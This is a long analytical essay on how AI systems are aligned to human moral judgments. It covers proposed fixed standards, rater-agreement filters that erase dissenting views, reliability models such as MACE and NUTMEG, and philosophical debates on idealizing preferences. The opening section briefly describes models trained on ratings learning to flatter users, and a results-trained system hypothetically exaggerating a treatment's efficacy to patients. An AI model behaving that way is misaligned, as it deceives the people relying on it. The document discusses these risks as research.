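In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose fixing some standards in advance that preferences cannot override. They want AI systems to be as competent as possible at solving the user's problem while remaining accurate, honest and lawful. Within those limits, a system can adapt to local customs and to disagreements such as individualism versus loyalty to family. If no answer satisfies all the limits, it should refuse.

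Kazeev and Phan mainly argue that people's choices often conflict with what they say they want. Users say they value honesty, but raters reward answers that agree with them, so a model trained on ratings learns to flatter. Kazeev and Phan would therefore judge a business plan by whether the business succeeds, and medical advice by whether the patient recovers. But a system trained only on results might learn to exaggerate how likely a treatment is to work so that patients keep taking it. They therefore treat honesty as a limit, so that no benefit to the patient can justify a lie.

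Critics may object that these standards reflect Western culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that they speak from within a tradition, but argue that each standard can be checked against something other than popular opinion. For example, forecasts can be compared with outcomes, and a model's stated confidence with its internal probabilities. This reply works better for accuracy than for lawfulness, because they define lawfulness by how predictably and impersonally officials apply rules, and officials can apply a cruel law that way.

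Their survey evidence is also uneven. They present reliance on personal connections as a majority value in parts of the Middle East. They cite a survey in which about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said people commonly get jobs this way, but people can report a practice without approving of it. The same survey provides better evidence on bribery, since fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe at work is never justifiable.

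Under this proposal, developers would set and publish the standards, and affected communities, researchers and regulators could challenge them. Kazeev and Phan argue from existing research and do not compare a model trained this way with an ordinary one.

The four standards also exclude less than Kazeev and Phan suggest. Kazeev and Phan object to AI systems that would endorse hitting children wherever most adults approve of it, but parents may legally hit their children in more than 130 jurisdictions. A chatbot there could describe the law accurately, report the evidence of harm honestly and still help a parent who wanted to use physical punishment. Requiring competence doesn't rule this out, because Kazeev and Phan generally let the user's goal determine which results matter. To make the chatbot refuse, developers would need to make a further moral judgment that the child's welfare matters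 more than the parent's wishes.

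## Audits of whose views the filters remove

A data filter is harder to challenge than the published standards Kazeev and Phan propose, because its rule may require only that raters agree with one another or pass an attention check, without mentioning morality. Such a rule can still remove one side of a moral disagreement, and nobody will notice without comparing the answers it removed with the ones it kept.

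### Four raters out of five

For three of the five parts of ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues had five workers relabel each item and kept it only if at least four of them agreed. Suppose that 20 percent of raters sincerely and reliably dissent on some item, and that the researchers draw five raters at random. The chance that at least four of them give the majority's label is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.737

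The chance that at least four give the dissenting label is

0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.007

The raters split three to two in the remaining 25.6 percent of cases, and the researchers drop those items. Among the items of this kind that they keep, only 0.9 percent have the dissenting label, although a fifth of raters hold that view.

The table compares this rule with two others, again with 20 percent dissent. Delphi used the majority view of three raters, and the part of ETHICS about character traits required all three raters to agree.

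| Rule | Kept with majority label | Kept with dissenting label | Dropped | Dissenting share of surviving labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 10.4% | 0% | 10.4% |
| Three out of three | 51.2% | 0.8% | 48.0% | 1.5% |
| Four out of five | 73.7% | 0.7% | 25.6% | 0.9% |

The two rules that demand more agreement leave the minority with far less of the data, even though they look like better quality control. Larger minorities are also underrepresented. If 40 percent of raters dissent, their view accounts for about 21 percent of the labels that survive the four-out-of-five rule.

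This matters more when the same people dissent each time. If a different fifth of raters disagrees on each item, everyone loses a few answers, but most of their views stay in the data. The filter removes nearly all trace of a coherent moral outlook when the same fifth disagrees on every item about a topic such as eating meat.

The longer stories in ETHICS came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether someone behaved badly. Hendrycks and colleagues filtered these more strictly, keeping a story only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95 percent of them agreed. If a fifth of users disagreed with the majority, this filter would almost always remove the story, so the dataset would omit it rather than give it the majority's label. The researchers also kept about 1,000 contested stories, on which 40 to 60 percent of voters agreed, to test whether models could recognize disagreement.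 Stories with agreement between 60 and 95 percent, which have a clear majority and a substantial minority, appear in neither collection.

Hendrycks and colleagues checked the short everyday items against another culture. Ten workers in India relabeled each one, and their majority matched the existing label 93.9 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that many mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms. But the Indian workers saw only items on which the original raters, from the United States, Canada and Britain, had agreed. The check can't show how often Indian raters would have agreed with each other on the items the filter dropped, and taking a majority of ten hides any minority view within India.

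### Agreement as a measure of reliability

Other filters remove people instead of items. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data labeling and argue that standard measures of quality reward researchers for removing dissenters. Most of these measures have the form

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that four raters agree on every item and a fifth disagrees with them on 30 percent. Of the ten pairs of raters, six always agree and four agree 70 percent of the time, so average agreement is 88 percent. If chance agreement is 50 percent, κ is 0.76. Dropping the fifth rater raises κ to 1, whether that person was careless or had a different view of the subject.

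Statistical models of rater reliability have the same weakness. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates the right answers and the raters' error rates together. A program can start by treating the majority's answers as correct and counting how often each rater departs from them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. This works well if the question is whether a photograph shows a cat, since people who look carefully will mostly agree. On a moral question, careful people may disagree, and the program has no other source of information about who is right.

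MACE, which Dirk Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, describes bad raters more explicitly. It assumes that each rater gives the correct label with probability θ, called the rater's competence, and otherwise "spams," choosing a label by some personal habit such as always clicking "no." The chance that a rater gives the correct label is therefore

θ + (1 − θ)g

where g is the chance that a spammed answer happens to be correct. Consider someone who thinks about every question but sincerely departs from the majority on 30 percent of them. If there are two labels, g is one-half and the program takes the majority's labels as correct, then 0.7 = θ + (1 − θ)/2, which makes θ 0.4. The model thus describes a conscientious dissenter as someone who clicked at random on 60 percent of the questions. Under the usual weighting, by the logarithm of a rater's odds of being correct, a rater who matches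 the majority 95 percent of the time would count about three and a half times as much as the dissenter.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how often such methods catch real spammers. They needed data that still included the spammers' answers, and only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable. In one, 123 people had rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety, and the original researchers had classed 19 of the raters as spammers. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers had answered 16 questions about their working lives, and 40 of the workers were spammers. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by MACE, by average agreement with other raters, and by a third method called CrowdTruth, then removed more and more of the lowest-ranked raters.

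On the Mechanical Turk survey, no method classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer. Removing someone improves that accuracy only if the person is a spammer, so at every cutoff at least half of the people removed must have been genuine respondents. On the chatbot data, MACE and average agreement did better than removing nobody, but they worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 percent of raters. Removing more than about 5 percent moved the average answer away from the genuine raters' average with every method.

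The methods failed partly because their designers misjudged how spammers behave. When Fleisig and colleagues added artificial raters who clicked at random, all three methods caught them fairly well. But most of the real spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always clicks the most popular answer agrees with other people quite often, so a filter based on agreement may keep that person and remove a thoughtful dissenter. This evidence comes from only two datasets, and the original researchers may have misclassified some of the spammers. Still, anyone who uses such a filter on moral questions should remove very few people.

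### Who fails attention checks

Attention checks avoid this problem because they don't depend on a person's opinions, but they can still remove some groups more than others. They are also common. In *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?*, Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2025) found that 42 percent of the 139 articles a leading psychology journal published in 2019 used attention checks to exclude respondents.

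In 2014, Berinsky, Margolis and Sances found that young, Black, male and less educated Americans were more likely than others to fail attention checks, and Alvarez and colleagues reported much the same in 2019. In a climate change survey that Juan and Revilla described in 2021, the nearly 58 percent of respondents who failed a check hidden in the instructions differed from the full sample in education and on five attitudes. But in experiments that asked respondents questions about a short practice story, performance on those questions was only modestly linked to age and race and had no consistent link to political party.

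Some of the gap may reflect real differences in attention. If young people skim more, removing the answers they gave without reading the question doesn't remove any views, though it leaves fewer young people in the sample. But the design of a check can also create a gap. The polling company YouGov found that deleting a line break from an attention check significantly raised the pass rate among people with small screens. In that survey, 61 percent of respondents used a phone, and phone users tend to be younger, poorer or less educated than people who use a computer. So a researcher who never saw the question on a phone could exclude more people without degrees because of its layout.

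The usual remedy is to weight the remaining respondents, as Awad and colleagues did with the Moral Machine's US players. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 respondents have no degree, and that 30 percent of them fail the check, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Removing those who fail leaves 210 people without degrees and 630 with them, so the share without degrees falls from 30 to 25 percent. Weighting restores the original shares, which avoids the kind of shift that occurs when a researcher drops everyone who fails a political knowledge quiz. But like screening, it relies on the assumption that the 90 excluded people without degrees would have answered like the 210 who passed.

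Weighting can do even less when a filter has removed people for their answers. In a group of 20 raters, 8 might disagree with the majority of the whole sample. If a reliability model removes 6 of those 8, only 2 of the remaining 14 raters are dissenters. Weighting the 14 up to represent 20 restores the group's full influence, but its recorded dissent is still 14 percent instead of 40. The weighted sample looks representative but overcounts the members who agreed with the majority.

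### Whether disagreement follows group lines

Disagreement is not spread evenly through the population, which makes these losses matter more. Much of the evidence for this comes from judgments about offensive language, which are close to moral judgments but not the same. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes earlier research in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with ordinary crowd workers about what counts as hate speech. In another project, people from the communities mentioned in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience and labeled the tweets differently from graduate students. Few such people work on crowdwork platforms, so a majority vote would nearly always overrule them.

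The chatbot ratings that Fleisig and colleagues used came from a dataset built to study such differences. *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 conversations. In the smaller of its two parts, every rater judged every conversation, so researchers can compare groups that saw the same material. But that part has only 123 raters. The dataset distinguishes two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups, which leaves an average of about four raters for each of the 30 combinations. The sample may be large enough to compare younger raters with older ones, but not to learn what older women of a particular ethnicity think. The paper also leaves open how many raters a conversation needs and how disagreement should affect a decision about safety.

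Changing whose judgments are counted can change the result. Munir and colleagues cite Jury Learning, a system that lets a developer choose the makeup of a panel and then predicts its verdict. Changing the panel altered 14 percent of decisions about whether a comment was toxic, and those are probably the cases people argue about.

Demographic labels are an imperfect guide to these disagreements. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) notes that background explains a substantial part of the variation in some datasets and very little in others. Two women of the same age and race may disagree about euthanasia. A dataset can therefore contain the right number of people from every group and still have lost a moral view held by some people in each.

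### Prejudice in the majority and the minority

Talat and colleagues object to averaging moral judgments even when nobody has filtered them. They compare it with a weight-guessing contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which the average guess came very close to the weight of an ox. The crowd could be right because the ox had a weight that anyone could check with a scale, but they call it a category error to treat morality as the same kind of question. They point out that most people in parts of Europe hold prejudiced views about Roma, and that a model trained on typical judgments from those places could inherit the prejudice. Americans once widely accepted slavery, and the average judgment in a dataset from that time would have gone against the abolitionists.

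The example of the Roma is convincing whether or not moral questions have right answers, because averaging can't correct a prejudice that most people share. But it doesn't show that minorities deserve more trust. Where most people reject a prejudice, the people who hold it are the dissenters, and a rule that protects dissent will protect them too. Ivey and colleagues cite a finding that politically conservative raters are less likely to label anti-Black language as toxic. A developer who sees that pattern may regard it as a legitimate difference of opinion, a prejudice, or some of each. A consensus filter can't distinguish these, because it keeps or removes a view according to how many people share it, so a prejudice that most people hold becomes the official label.

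In *Why we need biased AI*, Fabi and Hagendorff (2022) argue that neutrality is a myth and that developers should stop pursuing it and deliberately select training data that shows ethically desirable behavior. On this view, a consensus filter is wrong to select by popularity rather than merit. This position is at least candid, and it would let a developer reject anti-Roma labels even where they are popular. But the developer must know which behavior is desirable, so the raters no longer provide independent evidence about that.

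If a developer keeps every answer, careless clicks can make up most of the apparent support for a rare view. A developer who treats all disagreement as valuable may then protect a view that hardly anyone holds.

### Separating spam from dissent

Several recent methods try to remove spam without removing dissent. Ivey and colleagues' model, NUTMEG, changes one assumption of MACE by allowing each item to have a different correct label for each group of raters. A rater who disagrees with the overall majority but agrees with others in the same group therefore no longer looks incompetent.

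Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data, because nobody knows the true opinions behind real labels. They created 150 raters, 20 percent of them from a minority group, and 500 items with five ratings each. They varied how often the two groups disagreed and how often raters spammed. NUTMEG's estimates of the raters' competence correlated with their true competence at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE. NUTMEG also recovered most of the minority's opinions, while the older methods got more of them wrong as the groups disagreed about more items.

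Small groups remain a problem, because no statistical method can recover opinions that nobody recorded. With five ratings per item, a third of the items will have no rater from a group that makes up 20 percent of the pool, and 59 percent will have none from a group that makes up 10 percent. In the simulations, five ratings per item were enough for 92 percent accuracy on the views of a group that made up 30 percent of the raters, but reaching that accuracy for a group that made up 10 percent would have taken more than 15. Recruiting more members of small groups is cheaper than collecting more ratings from everybody.

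With real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels were better at predicting how each group would rate a text's politeness, but no better at predicting ratings of offensiveness. For this test, Ivey and colleagues left out every group that had supplied 5 percent of the labels or fewer, because there was too little data to train on. This was reasonable, but it meant that the test of a method designed to protect minorities excluded the smallest ones. Munir and colleagues cite a finding that researchers exclude minorities in this way during data preparation in 42 percent of experiments.

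NUTMEG also assumes that everyone in a group who is paying attention gives the same answer, so someone who disagrees with people of the same age or race still looks like a spammer. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead clusters raters by how much their labels agree, which could identify a moral outlook shared by people in different demographic groups. But people who click "no" on every item also agree with one another perfectly, so a researcher would have to check that a cluster isn't made up of spammers before treating it as a point of view.

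A team that overlaps with the one behind *The Consensus Trap* tried to judge the reasons people give. Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, took 600 highly contested stories from the Reddit forum and had a language model, GPT-5.1, score each comment from 1 to 5 on several qualities. To decide whether the person in the story caused harm, and whether they meant to, a program weighted each comment by

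(justification + deliberation) × absence of bias

and chose the answer with the greater total weight. A perfect comment gets 50. In the researchers' own example, one expert with a weight of 50 overrules ten trolls with a weight of 5 each, although these totals are equal and the program would have no reason to prefer the expert.

The method changed 62 percent of the verdicts, and human evaluators agreed with the new ones 86 percent of the time. But each old verdict came from the comment with the most net upvotes, so the 62 percent doesn't measure how often the method departed from what most commenters thought. Asking for reasons can expose people who didn't read the story, but weighting judgments by the quality of the reasons also reduces the influence of people who read carefully but write badly. These people may well include some of the same groups who fail attention checks.

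### Keeping each rater's answers

The simplest way to preserve dissent is to keep each rater's labels separate. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a model this way on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen people had labeled the posts as hate speech or not, with about three judging each post. The model used most of the same structure for every rater but had a separate final layer to predict each one's answer. The researchers compared it with an ordinary model trained on majority labels.

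Keeping the raters separate did not make the model worse at predicting the majority label. When the researchers combined its 18 predictions by majority vote, it had an F₁ score (a standard measure of accuracy, with a maximum of 100) of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for the ordinary model. Training took 22 minutes instead of 21. The researchers suggest that majority labels are inconsistent because different people judge different posts, so a phrase may count as hateful in one post and harmless in another only because the raters differed. On six emotion-labeling tasks the two approaches performed about equally well, though the new one had trouble with raters who had labeled few posts.

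The separate predictions also better indicated which posts people would disagree about, so a developer could use them to send contested cases to a human moderator. If the developer takes a majority vote at the end, as the researchers did to make their comparison, the minority is still outvoted each time. But the original answers are kept, so someone else can combine them differently. The model will also learn to imitate a spammer's answers as faithfully as anyone else's, so this approach still needs some way to remove people who answer without reading the posts.

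### Testing raters on facts

Fleisig and colleagues suggest using test questions whose answers a researcher can verify. In a moral survey, these could be about the facts of the case. After reading about an overcrowded lifeboat, a rater might have to say how many people were on board or who was injured. If there are five questions with five options each, and passing requires at least four correct answers, someone who clicks at random passes 0.7 percent of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for the dissenting fifth in ETHICS, but here the questions remove people for not reading. A careful reader who gets each question right 95 percent of the time passes 98 percent of the time, regardless of their view on throwing someone overboard.

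The questions should be answerable from the text alone. General knowledge questions would exclude people with less schooling, and long or badly formatted ones would bring back the problem YouGov found. Researchers should still report pass rates by age, education, ethnicity and device. They also need a separate way to detect language models, which can easily answer such questions.

Factual tests can't detect raters who read carefully and then hide what they think. Munir and colleagues describe workers, especially in poorer countries, who suppress their own judgment and guess what the client wants because they fear losing their pay. Rejecting workers for disagreeing with the majority gives them a good reason to do this. A filter based on agreement can make a minority view disappear before any answers are removed, because dissenters learn to give the expected answer. Paying workers for careful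 reading and promising not to reject them for their opinions would at least remove that incentive.

Outsiders can check whose views a filter removed only if the researchers save the removed answers. When Fleisig and colleagues asked the researchers behind earlier papers for their unfiltered data, they found that the removed answers had often been lost. For most existing datasets, it is therefore too late to find out whether the filters removed spammers or people with unpopular views.

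## Where correction ends and the designers' theory begins

Researchers can say they cleaned the data whether they deleted random clicks from a survey or deleted every judgment that conflicts with utilitarianism. The table lists five kinds of correction, from the one that needs the least moral theory to the one that needs the most.

| Correction | Moral premise it needs | Example of a dispute over the premise |
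|---|---|---|
| Removing random answers | Only an answer that expresses a view should count | Hardly any |
| Supplying agreed facts | These facts are relevant to the question | Whether to mention a patient's criminal record |
| Removing influences that respondents reject | People's general statements outrank their choices | Whether someone who calls a feature irrelevant but keeps using it is biased |
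| Enforcing consistency | The cases are alike, and this verdict is the one to change | Whether Push and Switch differ |
| Rejecting judgments that no favored theory supports | These are the right theories to consult | Whether the list includes "fair innings" |

### What each correction assumes

The premise for removing random answers assumes so little that nobody has a reason to deny it. The danger is that the reliability model used to find those answers may treat consistent dissent as random clicking. Researchers would then be making the last correction in the table but labeling it as the first.

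Agreement about the facts settles whether, for example, a patient has a criminal record, but not whether respondents should consider that record.

Removing influences that people themselves reject still requires the researcher to choose between their conflicting attitudes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a woman who wants her coworker to fail and suffer, but wishes she didn't want this. Most people would side with the wish, but both are her desires, and it takes a reason to let one overrule the other. Similarly, a survey respondent may say that working hours are irrelevant and then repeatedly choose the patient who works more. If the researcher sets the weight on working hours to zero, they favor the respondent's general statement over the respondent's choices. That is probably right for race, since few people would defend choices influenced by race once they noticed them.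 It would have been wrong for the participant in the kidney interviews who decided partway through that working hours mattered after all.

To make judgments consistent, designers must assume that the cases don't differ in any relevant way and decide which verdict to keep. They also assume that consistency matters more than the verdict they discard. Carlsmith asks why consistency should be a fixed requirement instead of one thing among many that a person cares about, though he suspects there is a good answer.

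The last correction needs a list of theories and a rule for counting them. Collective reflective equilibrium, for example, drops a public preference that conflicts with all or most of the theories on its list.

The order doesn't show how much each correction will change the results. Removing random answers can shrink apparent support for a rare view to a fifth of its size. Checking the public's preference for saving more lives against a list of theories may change nothing, because most of the theories support that preference.

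### Enoch's challenge

Some philosophers believe that things are valuable only because people want or approve of them. Many of these philosophers also want to correct what people want, which is puzzling. David Enoch made this point in his 2005 article "Why Idealize?" with the example of a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to replace a weak battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch that works well tracks it better. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, a weak battery would do no harm, since whatever the watch showed would be correct. In the same way, improving people's attitudes makes sense if those attitudes are evidence of some independent truth about value, but looks pointless if they are the source of value.

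Sobel, who had earlier attacked full-information accounts, defends idealization against this challenge and sets out the other reasons that Enoch considers. One is that idealized attitudes give more plausible results. Enoch replies that this makes idealization a patch, added after the theorist sees that people's actual desires give the wrong answers. Another is that people already idealize when they deliberate, for instance by trying to imagine an option more fully before choosing it. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent truth they might miss. He concedes that his argument does not rule out one position, in which a philosopher openly proposes to revise the ordinary understanding of value and keep idealizing without believing in an independent truth.

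Sobel's own answer is that an uninformed desire is, in a sense, for the option as the person falsely imagines it, not as it really is. He compares idealization to a careful ice cream tasting. The organizers cleanse the taster's palate between flavors, make sure the taster is equally hungry each time and vary the order. These steps give the taster an accurate impression of each flavor, and the organizers can take them without knowing which flavor the taster will prefer. Sobel also denies that people's present desires have a special status in determining what is good for them. For example, butter pecan may suit someone who has never tried it and doesn't want any.

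In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch rejects Sobel's defense. Dale Dorsey argues that subjectivism itself requires people's attitudes to be idealized, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

Sobel was writing about what is good for a person, but his reasoning also applies to moral surveys. It supports only some of the corrections. It justifies telling respondents what life on dialysis is like, so that they judge the patients' real situation. It gives less support for correcting bias, since a respondent can see two patients accurately and still favor one because of race. It gives no support for making verdicts match or for discarding a preference that utilitarians and Kantians both reject. Developers who believe in an independent moral truth can defend those corrections as Enoch defends the new battery, but they must explain why the corrected judgments should be closer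 to that truth.

### Monstrous judgments and worthless ones

A developer who corrects human judgments only for inattention and factual errors may be left with some terrible ones. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made this objection to reflective equilibrium in 2010. They imagined someone who sincerely believes that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. This person may be calm, well informed and certain, with nothing to gain. If the belief counts as a considered judgment, the person can adjust their principles to fit it and reach a coherent equilibrium. Kelly and McGrath conclude that coherence can't make up for an unreasonable starting point.

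Rawls's early list offers a partial defense, because it required judges to consider each person's interest as carefully as their own, and a believer in random killing seems not to have done so. But a person could understand exactly what the victims lose and remain unmoved. One such respondent among thousands would not affect a survey's result, but a cruel view that most people share would determine it. Many such shared views have rested on factual errors, such as false beliefs about the people whom a society enslaved, and supplying facts would weaken them. Kelly and McGrath, however, constructed their example so that no factual error remains.

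Removing such a judgment requires a moral premise, but not a whole theory. A developer can be more certain that random killing is wrong than that any general theory is right, and can exclude the judgment on that ground alone. The exclusion is the developer's own moral commitment, and nobody should report it as a survey finding.

Kelly and McGrath also argue that Rawls's filters exclude too much. A person of color benefits from the principle that employers may not discriminate by skin color. If researchers discard judgments that would benefit the judge, they will discard this person's judgment that such discrimination is wrong. T. R. Edward replies that the person can start from other cases, such as a university that fires someone over a tattoo irrelevant to the job. A principle that explains why this firing is wrong will also protect people from discrimination by skin color. The reply works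 where a neutral case is similar enough to the excluded one, but it is hard to think of one that could replace what dialysis patients know about waiting for a kidney.

Peter Singer wants to give no weight to judgments about cases. In 1974 he suggested that they probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex and the body, and customs that once helped groups survive. He argued that a theory gains nothing by fitting judgments with such origins, so it might be best to forget them and start again from principles as close to self-evident as possible. In 2005 he used Greene's experiments to argue that the refusal to push a man off a footbridge is an evolved reaction to violence at close range. He kept the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, which he thought might come from reason.

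If Singer is right, developers have no use for better filters, because the data contain nothing worth recovering. But he too needs a moral judgment to start from. Knight points out in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so justifying them requires some appeal to human judgment. Even the claim that five deaths are worse than one is a judgment, though an unusually secure one. Singer's drowning child argument persuades people because they are sure that the child must be saved. He can say that he uses this verdict only to show people what they are already committed to, but then the argument gives someone who would sooner abandon the verdict no reason to donate.

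Both objections give developers reason to rely more on their own moral views and less on respondents'. Kelly and McGrath's objection supports excluding clearly unreasonable judgments, while Singer's goes further and would replace the survey with moral theory.

### Which idealization?

Carlsmith argued in 2021 that there are many ways to idealize a person, that they may lead to different values, and that no neutral standard determines which way is right. He contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in a particular place in its code. Engineers could make this robot far better informed and then look there to check that its goal hadn't changed. People have no such place to check, only a tangle of desires, habits and principles that idealization is supposed to turn into a definite set of values. If a person's true values are by definition whatever the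 procedure produces, nobody can use them to check the result.

He gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. A fully informed version of an altruist would presumably have read it. An altruist who learns that the novel would have this effect on them thinks of it as a kind of brainwashing, but would call it an insight after reading it.

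Requiring full information may not be enough to choose the correction procedure without consulting anyone's attitudes, because people who learn the same things in a different order may end up with different values. Facts alone also don't determine how much weight a simple principle should have against a strong intuition, or what counts as a bias when there is no independent truth to compare judgments with.

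The person's present attitudes might instead determine how they should reflect. But the same person can hold conflicting views about how to reflect, just as they can about what to value. This approach also assumes that their views about reflection can't be wrong, yet someone who learns that their favorite method would make them give up a cherished value may reasonably start to doubt the method.

That leaves the attitudes the person would have after idealization, but relying on them is circular, like a group trying to choose the best voting rule by voting under the best rule. Requiring the idealized person to approve of the procedure doesn't help, because someone who has been successfully brainwashed will usually approve of the brainwashing too.

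The extreme case is *coherent extrapolated volition*, a goal Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 for a future AI far more intelligent than people. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act on those wishes where they agreed. Yudkowsky wanted to keep programmers from imposing the values of their own time on everyone who came later.

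But each condition leaves something to decide. People wish to be different in conflicting ways, and "growing up together" could mean many different histories. Yudkowsky adds that the extrapolation should proceed as people would wish it to, which leads back to the circularity that Carlsmith describes. Acting only where the wishes agree applies a consensus filter to imaginary people. If the AI reached a conclusion that horrified everyone alive, they couldn't tell whether it was moral progress or a mistake in the extrapolation. By contrast, a respondent who changes their mind after reading ten facts about kidney disease can at least say whether the new view seems better.

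Carlsmith considers the hope that different idealization procedures will agree. Even partial agreement would be useful. For example, hardly any plausible idealized version of a person would want to devote their life to eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake by nearly every standard. Another suggestion is to idealize a person in small steps, with the person approving each one before the next. The person then doesn't have to trust an unfamiliar, vastly larger mind, but every step still involves a value judgment, and early steps can shift the balance between the person's conflicting desires.

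Carlsmith ends up treating idealized selves as advisers whose advice a person may take or refuse. The same approach suits developers, who can find out what respondents would say if they were better informed, more consistent or more impartial, and publish all three results. Developers then choose which of these to build into a product, and they should defend that choice as their own.

### How much revision to allow

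*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* turns the question of how far to revise people's judgments into a number. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) wrote a computer model of a person who adjusts judgments and principles to each other. The model begins with the judgments the person accepts and finds the theory that scores best given those judgments. It then finds the judgments that score best given that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The score is

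Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

*Account* measures how closely the theory's implications match the person's current judgments. *Systematicity* is higher when a few principles imply a great deal. *Faithfulness* measures how many of the original judgments survive. Each measure has a maximum of 1, and their weights add up to 1.

In one of their examples, a person can accept or reject seven statements and starts with five judgments. A single principle implies four of them and leaves the fifth open. The person can deal with the fifth judgment in three good ways, each of which lowers a different part of the score. The model squares deviations, so one deviation in seven lowers the score by (1/7)², or 1/49, of the relevant weight. The last column uses the researchers' weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

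| Treatment of the fifth judgment | What it lowers | Loss | Loss with their weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it up | Faithfulness | α_F / 49 | 0.002 |
| Keep it unexplained | Account | α_A / 49 | 0.007 |
| Add it as a second principle | Systematicity | α_S / 49 | 0.011 |

The best-scoring result is therefore the one that sacrifices the criterion with the smallest weight. With these weights, the person gives up the judgment. If faithfulness had a weight of 0.40, account 0.35 and systematicity 0.25, the person would keep it and adopt a second principle. The judgments and the logic are the same in both cases, and only the weights differ.

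At the extremes, the model reproduces two positions in the philosophical debate. The person never has to give up an original judgment if faithfulness has all the weight. If it has none, as Singer would presumably prefer, any single principle can get a perfect score as long as the person accepts exactly what it implies. In this example, two principles that contradict each other would both score 1. Coherence alone isn't enough to choose between them, so the choice has to rest on either the original judgments or a moral premise from outside the model.

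The model's measure of faithfulness penalizes dropping an original judgment but not adding a new one. In the example, the person starts with no view of the principle or its rival, and ends up accepting the principle and rejecting the rival. A program that corrected survey data this way could attribute verdicts to respondents that they never gave and still receive the maximum score for faithfulness.

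Beisbart and colleagues leave open what the right weights are. They suggest that the method itself might require particular values, that the values might depend on the topic, or that each person might choose them. Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and the researchers answer that how conservative it is depends on the weight given to faithfulness. Later simulations compared the model with deliberately conservative strategies, and it did best when account and systematicity had most of the weight. But performance was judged by criteria such as removing contradictions, and someone who cares more about keeping people's convictions could reasonably choose different weights.

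Even fixed weights don't guarantee a single answer. In another of the examples, two incompatible principles fit the original judgments equally well, and the program picks between them at random. The problem is larger for groups. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models a community in which every member is sure to reach an equilibrium, and finds it surprisingly difficult to get the members to converge on a small number of equilibria. A developer who publishes one coherent set of principles as the public's considered view has probably chosen it from several.

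### Uncorrected data also reflect choices

Defenders of correction can reply that the data was never neutral, because the designers had already chosen the questions, response options, wording, pay and recruitment sites before anyone answered. The Moral Machine's designers left out race and gave players no way to treat people equally when judging a crash, and both choices changed the results more than many filters would. Leaving random clicks in the data is also a choice, and it pulls every result toward an even split.

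The reply is correct, so a developer can't avoid responsibility by refusing to correct anything. But that doesn't make every correction acceptable. Unlike a badly designed question, which limits what people can say, a correction can reverse what they said. Developers should examine the survey's design as critically as the corrections, and they should keep the original answers so that other researchers can correct them differently, or ask a better question and compare the results. If the answers are overwritten, only the first correction is left.

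### Four tests of excess

At least one of four tests should detect a correction that relies too heavily on the designers' theory. None of them requires knowing the right answer to the moral question.

A researcher can test a correction by showing people their original and corrected verdicts, explaining the change and asking which verdict they stand by. Respondents would probably endorse dropping the preference for sparing executives found in the Moral Machine experiment. Equal treatment was the most common answer about status when players could set their preferences on sliders after the game, and most people in Bigman and Gray's separate survey wanted self-driving cars to ignore status. Artificial improved democracy includes part of this test, because it accepts a change of mind only if respondents consider the new information relevant.

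It isn't enough to ask people afterward whether they accept a correction. In Carlsmith's example, a reader whom a novel has turned into an egoist will endorse having read it. The researcher should therefore ask people whether they accept the procedure before it begins, and again once they know where it leads. If they accept it only afterward, it may have changed their values instead of revealing them. A correction that fails this test can still be right, since a bigot may refuse to give up a prejudice, but the researcher then can't call the result the respondents' own considered view.

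**Did the designers fix the correction before they saw the results?** If not, they can try several filters and keep the one whose results they like, perhaps without realizing it. Bigman and Gray passed this test by registering their exclusion rules in advance. But a correction can pass and still depend on the designers' theory, since a utilitarian could register a plan to delete every non-utilitarian verdict.

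The test also seems to conflict with reflective equilibrium, in which an unacceptable result is a reason to reconsider the rule. Researchers can use both if they split the data. They develop and revise the rule on a random half of the respondents, write down the final version, and apply it unchanged to the other half.

Designers can test whether the corrected data could still contradict them by running the correction on invented respondents who read carefully, know the facts and firmly disagree with them. Suppose 1,000 such respondents all approve of Switch and reject Push, and the designers' program makes each person's verdicts match by always changing the one on Push. The corrected data will then show unanimous support for pushing the man. Real respondents' verdicts on Push could not affect the result either.

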